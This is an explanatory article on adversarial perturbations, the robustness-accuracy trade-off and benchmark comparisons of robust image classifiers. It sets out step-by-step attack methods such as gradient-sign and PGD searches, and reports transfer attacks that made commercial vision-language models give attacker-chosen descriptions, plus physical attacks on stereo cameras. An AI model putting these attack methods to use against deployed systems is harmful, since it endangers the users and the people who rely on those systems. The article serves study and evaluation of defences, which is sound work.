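# Adversarial perturbations and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

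## Adversarial perturbations and the two accuracies of a classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine learning model err. The usual example involves an image classifier, a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Someone who knows how the classifier works can often turn a correct label into a wrong one by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, an attack on an already trained model, and lists work on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. Attacks on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, followed in 2013.

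Engineers can make a model harder to fool by training it on perturbed inputs, but models trained that way usually do worse on unaltered ones. None of the 186 robust image classifiers compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) is as accurate on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier. NIST calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent", but researchers disagree about whether it is and what causes it. Their arguments depend on the exact definitions of robustness and accuracy.

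### Loss, risk and the perturbation budget

A classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Training requires a loss, L(x, y), which measures how wrong the model is on an example with input x and correct label y. For a picture, x is a long list of pixel values. Neural networks mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

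The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. Training uses the slopes with respect to the model's weights, which are its internal parameters, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed and the slopes taken with respect to the pixels, gives a direction in which to change the picture to raise the loss.

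Two averages follow. In the notation of Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, slightly simplified, they are:

standard risk = E[ L(x, y) ]

robust risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over inputs and labels from the data distribution, δ is the perturbation, and Δ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary picks a separate δ for each input after seeing it. The label y does not change.

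The set Δ normally contains every δ whose size, as measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For this dataset, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

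These budgets permit different kinds of change. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Moving them all by the full amount gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, lets a single pixel value move by half its full range. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and ε. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets small enough that no allowed change should alter the true label, and they describe robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient.

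If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. Standard accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, is then one minus the standard risk. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, is one minus the robust risk.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why a change as small as 8/255 per pixel can matter to a model that tolerates ordinary noise. The classifier computes a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the adversary changes the score most by moving every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according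 to the sign of its weight. Each coordinate then shifts the score in the same direction by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight of size 0.01. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, so changing every coordinate by ε = 8/255 can shift the score by 30.72 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, although each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003. A correctly classified picture with a score of +0.9 can therefore fall to −0.06 and be misclassified.

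Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each coordinate moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. This is about 55 times smaller than the adversary's shift, and the ratio grows with the number of coordinates. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail badly against a chosen perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated such a failure with a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable, the error rose to 99%.

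It is less clear how far this account extends to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above proves that tiny changes can add up, but it is weaker evidence that deep networks fail for this reason.

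### Finding the perturbation

Nobody can work out a deep network's worst perturbation directly from its weights, so an attacker has to search for it. The methods below are white-box attacks, which assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model in order to test the worst case.

The fast gradient sign method, also from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

1. Compute the loss on the input x with its correct label y.
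2. Compute the slope of that loss with respect to each coordinate of x.
3. Discard the sizes of the slopes and keep their signs. Add ε to each coordinate with a positive slope and subtract ε from each with a negative one.

The attacked input is x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). The perturbation it adds is the worst one within the budget for the linear classifier, but may not be for a deep network, because the gradient can change between x and the edge of the budget.

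Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, replaces the single leap with many short steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the slopes at the current point, and move each coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a coordinate has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
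4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

With a budget of 8, a pixel with brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at a random value of 103 and moves in steps of 2, it might climb to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the slope changes sign, the next step reverses direction, which the one-step method cannot do.

The search can still stop at a perturbation that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined this problem by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were similar, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They could not rule out isolated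 perturbations with a much higher loss.

### Adversarial training

The same paper set out the now usual form of adversarial training. The goal is to choose weights θ that minimise the robust risk:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem, the maximum, is the attacker's. The outer one is ordinary training, only with a worse loss. In practice the two alternate, as the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lay out:

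1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Run an attack such as PGD on each example against the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples, then return to step 1.

Step 3 treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbations are worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this under suitable conditions, where the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation. Adversarial training of deep networks does not meet these conditions, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The support for the procedure is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

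For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved directly. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and define the margin as y(w·x + b), where b is a constant offset. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every margin. If a coordinate's average link to the label is weaker than ε, using it takes away more worst-case margin than it adds on average. This pushes training toward dropping the coordinate, even if it helps on unaltered data.

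The quality of the inner search strongly affects how robust the network becomes. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on inputs attacked with one gradient-sign step. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks withstood only that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Longer searches require more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten PGD steps of 2/255 each within a budget of 8/255, and estimated that such an attack takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary training step.

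### Why measured robust accuracy is usually too high

Measuring a model's robust accuracy exactly would require checking every allowed perturbation of every test input. Croce and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs.

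A model's accuracy on perturbed images can vary considerably with the attack used. One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step gradient-sign attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label of a given input. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are sometimes close. For one model of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and reports 93.96% measured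 with attacks, so the true figure lies between the two. But the developers had trained that model for certification. For other models the lower bound is often far too low, and most published figures come from attacks alone.

Before researchers agreed on a common test, weak attacks made many defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to PGD, whose fixed step size suits some models but not others. The cross-entropy loss also fails to guide the attack when a model is extremely confident, because the gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero and the attack stops making progress. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes none of the labels. One CIFAR-10 model had an apparent robust accuracy of 79.67% against an improved PGD that used the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16%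 when the attack used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the scale-free loss to target specific wrong labels. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so a flat loss surface does not stop it. The attacks run in sequence, each on the inputs the earlier ones failed to break, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

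Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with no random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. AutoAttack remains the usual benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because it is popular. No standard attack is reliable on models that randomise their output or have zero gradients, so Croce and colleagues exclude such models from their leaderboard. They also invite attacks tailored to particular defences. An AutoAttack figure is still an upper estimate of robust accuracy, though a much tighter one than those in the early literature.

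### How the two errors fit together

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. Consider an input on which some allowed perturbation, possibly no change at all, produces a wrong label. Either the model is already wrong on the unaltered input, or it is right there and some perturbation makes it wrong. No input falls under both descriptions, and every robust error falls under one of them. The share of inputs of the first kind is the standard error. The share of the second kind is the boundary error, so named because these inputs lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches labels. Hence:

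robust error = standard error + boundary error

The CIFAR-10 model above had a standard error of 12.7% and, under twenty-step PGD, a robust error of at least 54.2%. Its boundary error was thus at least 41.5%.

Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed standard accuracy, and a gain in standard accuracy raises robust accuracy by the same amount if the boundary error does not change. The identity does not imply a trade-off, because it holds for every classifier on every dataset and does not require one term to grow when the other shrinks. Suppose all inputs of one class sit at −1 on a line, all inputs of the other at +1, and ε is 0.5. A classifier that switches labels at 0 has no standard error and no boundary error. Zhang and colleagues used the identity to design TRADES, a training loss with one term for accuracy and one for robustness, but being able to weight the two goals does not show that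 they conflict.

A conflict between robustness and accuracy that no better model or larger training set could remove has to come from the data distribution. The reference point for such a conflict is the Bayes classifier, which outputs the most probable label for each input and so has the highest possible standard accuracy. It can still make errors, since two classes may share some inputs, and Tsipras and colleagues stress that it does not have to be robust.

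Zhang and colleagues give a small example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. The Bayes classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, but every input is within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100% and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right on half the inputs and no perturbation changes its answer, so its standard and robust accuracy are both 50%. The two goals conflict here because a perturbation within the budget can change the true label, while robust risk is still measured against the label of the original input.

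## Evidence that learned models fail on small targeted changes

The striped interval is a constructed example. In 2013 and 2014, researchers made the basic measurements on models trained on real data, and have since repeated them on far larger systems, including commercial models released in 2026. The experiments differ widely in what they count as a small change, so an error rate means little without the size of the change that produced it.

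### The first measurements

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an attack on software that classifies PDF files as legitimate or malicious. Each classifier receives a file as a list of counts, one for each of about 100 keywords that describe the file's internal structure. Deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF, but adding content is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. The researchers limited the number of keywords it could add, and set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

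One target was a linear support vector machine, which is trained to find the straight boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file almost always got it past the classifier. Because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, the attack kept adding the most heavily weighted keyword until it reached a cap, then moved on to the next. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade.

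Small neural networks with one hidden layer looked much safer because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, which stalled the gradient search after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known legitimate ones, the search could continue and far more files evaded detection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed the same problem in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for a very small change to an image that would produce a wrong label, and measured its size as the square root of the average squared pixel change, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. For small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the average was about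 0.06. The informative figure is the size of the change rather than the error rate, which is 100% almost by design because the search continues until the label changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the maximum perturbation size in advance and counted the errors under their one-step gradient-sign attack. They tested "maxout" networks, a design of the time built from nearly linear pieces.

| Experiment | Model and data | Size of the change | Result |
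|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Linear support vector machine, PDF files | 5 to 10 added keywords | Almost all malicious files pass |
| Szegedy and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet photographs | 0.0065 on average (root mean square) | Wrong label, by design of the search |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Small networks, MNIST digits | About 0.06 on average (root mean square) | 100% error, by design of the search |
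| Goodfellow and colleagues | Linear classifier, MNIST, ten digits | 0.25 (ℓ∞) | 99.9% error |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 (ℓ∞) | 89.4% error |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (ℓ∞), on rescaled pixels | 87.15% error |

Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the attack moved each value by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The networks also assigned high probabilities to their wrong answers. The MNIST maxout network, for example, gave its wrong labels on the attacked digits an average probability of 97.6%.

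Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether only one type of model was vulnerable. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, had a 97.5% error rate at the same perturbation budget. A shallow radial basis function network, which is confident only near patterns it has stored, had a 55.4% error rate, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, however. When the researchers tried deeper and more flexible versions, every model that curved enough to resist the attack also had a high error rate on its training data. This is an early sign of the conflict between robustness and accuracy, although the high training error may only mean that the training method failed to find a good model.

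### Random noise of the same size

Any classifier will fail if its input changes enough, so these results need a control. Szegedy and colleagues provided one by adding random noise to the digits. The networks got only 0 to 3% of the noisy digits wrong, even though the noise was larger on average than the chosen changes, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size.

In a second control, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on noisy images would protect a digit network against adversarial perturbations, as it should if those perturbations were just unlucky draws of noise. They trained one network on images in which every pixel moved up or down at random by the full budget, and another on images with random changes of any size within the budget. Under the gradient-sign attack, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, close to the 89.4% of a network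 trained on unaltered images. Training on gradient-sign examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Random changes mostly cancel out, so a noisy training image is often no harder to classify than the original, and sometimes easier. Training on noisy images therefore includes very few examples of the combination of changes that would make the network misclassify an image.

An adversarial perturbation can succeed even if its direction is only roughly right. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit step by step along the attack direction and plotted the network's scores. The network gave wrong answers over a long, unbroken stretch of the line, whereas rare and isolated weak points would have produced only scattered errors. This tolerance makes it more plausible that a perturbation computed for a different model, or even for a different image, would work.

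### Transfer between models and universal perturbations

A perturbation transfers when an attacker computes it on one model and it fools another. Biggio and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had no access to the malware detector's weights or training data. The attacker knew the type of classifier and the keyword list, and could submit files to see how the detector labelled them. The attacker trained a substitute on 100 files labelled this way, a fifth as many as the detector had trained on, and then built files to evade the substitute. These files evaded the real detector almost as often as files built with full knowledge of it. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations also transfer between image networks with different designs, and between networks trained on separate parts of the data.

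Different models often assign the same wrong label to an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on digits that had fooled a maxout network. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With nine wrong digits available, independent and evenly spread mistakes would agree about 11% of the time. A radial basis function network matched the maxout network's mistakes less often, at 54.3%. Researchers dispute why the agreement is so strong, and the answer bears on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

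Attacks designed for one model can also fool others, so combining several models may offer little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve digit-recognition networks, each trained from a different random start. The averaged output was wrong on 91.1% of examples designed to attack the whole group and 87.9% of examples designed to attack only one member.

For some models, a single perturbation can change the labels of many inputs. The worst perturbation for the linear classifier in the previous section depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every picture. In the CIFAR-10 example, it lowers every score by 0.96, which flips the label of every picture whose score lies between 0 and 0.96.

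The slopes of a deep network differ from image to image, so experiments are needed to show whether a single perturbation can work across many images. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations Across Different Architectures and Datasets* (2022) cites earlier work in which one perturbation disrupted a classifier on any image in a dataset with high probability. Researchers call these perturbations universal, although they usually fail on other datasets. The 2022 paper extended the idea to stereo networks, which estimate distance from a pair of cameras, with perturbations that disrupt several such networks. An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance, without seeing the image it will alter.

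### Files, messages and cameras

For inputs other than images, "small" needs a different definition. In the malware experiment, nobody looks at the keywords, and the change counts as small because it takes little effort and leaves the harmful code working. Biggio and colleagues describe a similar limit for spam. Senders disguise tell-tale words or insert words typical of legitimate mail, but they can change only so many words before the message stops making sense. Large language models are also sensitive to crafted inputs.

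An attacker usually cannot edit a camera's pixels and has to change the scene or the lens instead. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratched a transparent lens cover. At night, the scratches raised a vision system's distance estimates by 23.0% or lowered them by 32.4%, depending on the aim of the attack. An error of that size would put an object 20 metres away at 24.6 or 13.5 metres.

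In September 2026, a team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida reported that plain stripes or checks can cause a similar error in stereo cameras. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes one test in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement gives no error rates.

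Repeating patterns can mislead a stereo system because of how it measures distance. The system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures the sideways shift between them, which is larger for nearer points. For two cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 500 divided by the shift in pixels, so a car 10 metres away has a shift of 50 pixels. If the car carries a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, the two images match just as well at 60 pixels, which means 8.3 metres, or at 40 pixels, which means 12.5 metres. The system has to select one of these matches and can select the wrong one.

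A striped object should not be expected to fool every stereo camera, because repetition alone is not always enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a plainly repeated pattern confined to a small patch, and the system estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Its patches needed a more carefully designed structure to have much effect. The Florida team says a small pattern can suffice if the attacker places it well, so the two results may be compatible.

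None of these camera attacks is small in the strict sense. Like adversarial perturbations, they leave the true answer unchanged, but the stripes on a car and the scratches on a lens cover are plainly visible, and the changes are not limited to a few brightness steps. The Florida result is also not specific to machine learning. Conventional stereo algorithms with no learned parts had the same weakness, and ordinary fences can cause the same failure without an attacker. The result is good evidence that perception systems can fail on harmless-looking patterns, but only indirect evidence about the perturbations that robustness benchmarks measure.

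### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

Defensive distillation, an early and prominent defence, trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities that a first network assigns to each label. It stopped the attacks known at the time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three stronger attacks, which limited the number of changed coordinates, the ℓ2 norm of the change and its ℓ∞ norm. All three found adversarial examples for 100% of the images tested on distilled networks. On undefended networks, they also needed smaller changes than earlier attacks did. The older attacks were therefore weak in general, and resisting them was little evidence that distillation worked.

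The scratched-lens experiment showed the same pattern ten years later. He and colleagues fine-tuned the depth model to resist the scratches, then adapted the attack to the new model. The shifts were +20.2% and −33.5%, almost the same as before fine-tuning and slightly worse in one direction.

These are single cases. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation covered far more defences and found milder failures overall. It lowered nearly every published robustness figure, but for 35 of the 49 models the drop was 10 percentage points or less, so most of those defences still offered some protection.

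Evaluators concluded that a defence must be tested against attacks designed with knowledge of it, and that a model isn't necessarily safe because an attack's search stalls. The small networks in the malware experiment had already illustrated the second point in 2013. Evaluators can check an attack by comparing it with perturbations transferred from another model, since an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who borrows perturbations. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on gradient-sign examples narrowly fails this check. It misclassified 17.9% of examples computed against itself and 19.6% of those computed against the original network, so the one-step attack was evidently missing some damaging changes within its size limit.

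### Larger models and current systems

The early networks were tiny by present standards, and more data or parameters might have removed the problem. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are changed. They averaged this rate over six kinds of change, including random colour shifts, geometric masks laid over the picture, image corruptions and artistic renderings.

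With x as the number of training images, the average success rate in per cent followed

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(x)

Ten times more data therefore lowered it by about 3.2 percentage points. The formula gives about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion. If the trend continued, lowering it from 23% to 10% through data alone would take more than 10,000 times as many images.

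Model size had a stronger association with robustness, at 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Model size and dataset size are hard to separate because larger models usually train on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of model size fell only to 12.5. Some individual models were also far from the fitted line. DINOv2-G had the lowest rate, 10.3%, with about 1.1 billion parameters but only 142 million carefully selected training images. Some models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that rate. The researchers credit the quality of DINOv2-G's data, but the models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data quality.

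The study is less relevant to adversarial perturbations in the strict sense than its title suggests, because it placed no limit on the size of the changes, many of which are plainly visible, and used no gradient attacks. A model could improve on all six kinds of change and remain just as vulnerable to PGD. However, one of the smaller experiments does resemble the history of defences. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned an older network, ResNet50, on images overlaid with geometric masks. The network then performed better on masks with new shapes, but not on masks in new colours.

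Tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are closer to the original experiments. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tried two kinds of attack on four small open models. One aimed to spoil the model's description of a picture, and the other to make the model describe a different picture chosen in advance. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, which is roughly three times the usual ImageNet budget. They computed gradients only through the vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. The encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters.

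Spoiling the description worked on 93.0% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model. Imposing a chosen description was much harder, succeeding on 41% of images for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision was still not robust, since its descriptions were as easy to spoil as Qwen2.5-VL's. Another language model judged whether two one-sentence descriptions had the same content, so the very high spoiling rates depend partly on how strictly it judged.

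Developers of commercial models do not publish their weights, so attackers have to build their attacks on other models and rely on them transferring. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*) adjusted a picture until several openly available image encoders represented it much like a chosen target picture, then showed it to commercial models. An earlier version of the method compared one random crop of each picture at every step, and progress was erratic because the gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated. Averaging over many crops, along with other refinements, raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

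Zhao and colleagues report that the earlier version of the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on models such as GPT-4o. It succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that newer models can be harder to fool with a given attack, although the improved version recovered part of the drop in success rate.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture to find which regions most affected a model's description, then allowed larger pixel changes in those regions. The attack made GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give the attacker's chosen description in up to 97% of cases. The best rate was still 93% when the researchers chose the regions with an open model and never queried the commercial one beforehand. They measured the altered pictures' visible quality by signal-to-noise ratio and report values above 30 decibels,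 which correspond to a root-mean-square change of less than about 8 brightness steps per pixel value.

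## How much standard accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robust models usually report standard and robust accuracy, but rarely the accuracy of an ordinary model trained only on unaltered images. Without it, readers cannot tell how much standard accuracy the robust model lost. Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany compiled *VanillaBench* in July 2026 to supply that figure. It compares the standard accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with that of several ordinary, or "vanilla", models.

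### Four settings and several baselines

The models fall into four groups by dataset and perturbation budget. Two of the groups use CIFAR-10, one for each norm. Both CIFAR datasets have 60,000 small pictures, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes rather than ten, so it has 500 training examples per class instead of 5,000. CIFAR-100 models must also distinguish similar classes, such as maples and oaks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes.

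| Setting | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Mean loss against the best | Mean loss against the median | Mean loss against the same or a related architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
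| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Losses are in percentage points of standard accuracy. The best and median ordinary models come from Papers with Code, a public collection of published results. On ImageNet, comparing with the median model instead of the best nearly halves the loss, because the collection includes models that learned from only a few examples per class and scored as low as 38.1%. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model published by the same year. Doing so made almost no difference, since the best ordinary CIFAR models date from 2019 and 2020 and the best ImageNet model from 2022.

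The best ordinary model usually differs from a robust one in more than its training loss. It may also have a newer design or have been trained on far more data. Bunzel tried to control for data by excluding models that Papers with Code marks as using extra training images, but the top accuracy stayed the same in every setting. The marking is unreliable, because CoCa, the top model on ImageNet, was not excluded even though it was first trained on billions of other images.

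For the last column, Bunzel looked up an ordinary model with the same or a related architecture (arrangement of layers). This comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training.

### One model against five baselines

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers that are 16 times as wide as in the basic design. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it, and another research group later added a component called MeanSparse. The modified network has a standard accuracy of 93.60% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack.

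| Ordinary baseline | Accuracy | Loss of the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 5.9 |
| Median model on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 5.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed in *VanillaBench* | 96.00% | 2.4 |
| WideResNet-40-8, as listed in *VanillaBench* | 95.34% | 1.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.2 |

For an organisation choosing a model to deploy, the relevant loss is the 5.9 points between the robust model and the best ordinary one. Of 10,000 unaltered pictures, the robust model gets 640 wrong and the best ordinary model 50, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of robust training needs to compare the same network trained both ways, but nobody has published the accuracy of WideResNet-94-16 with ordinary training. Results for smaller WideResNets suggest a loss of one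 or two points, though this estimate is imprecise because the two accuracies reported for WideResNet-28-10 differ by 1.2 points.

The robust accuracy of 75.28% is too high. RobustBench also records a stronger attack, which computes slopes using a smooth approximation of part of the network. This attack lowered the figure to 73.10% and moved the model to second place. Out of 10,000 pictures, the model classifies 7,310 correctly under this attack, 2,050 correctly only when they are unaltered, and 640 incorrectly even when they are unaltered. The leaderboard's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so the gain in robustness is far larger than the loss in standard accuracy under any of these baselines.

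### Errors in the matched comparison

Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models in *VanillaBench*, but 94 of these matches are only to a related architecture. For example, the widely used WideResNet-70-16 is matched to WideResNet-40-8, which has roughly a seventh as many weights. A larger ordinary network would probably be more accurate, so this substitution probably understates the loss.

An apparent mistake inflates the accuracy losses that Bunzel reports on CIFAR-100. The most robust model there has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its matched baseline. The baseline would then be 95.34%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on the much easier CIFAR-10. The largest loss, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline for a model that RobustBench lists at 60.86%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the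 correct baseline is probably near 80%, and the reported mean loss of 17.5 points is too high.

Comparing only exact matches avoids both problems but leaves smaller samples. The mean loss is then 7.9 points for 41 CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ budget, 4.0 for 9 with the ℓ2 budget, 14.0 for 10 CIFAR-100 models and 8.5 for the 30 ImageNet models. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older recipe, though improved versions exist, so 8.5 may be an underestimate.

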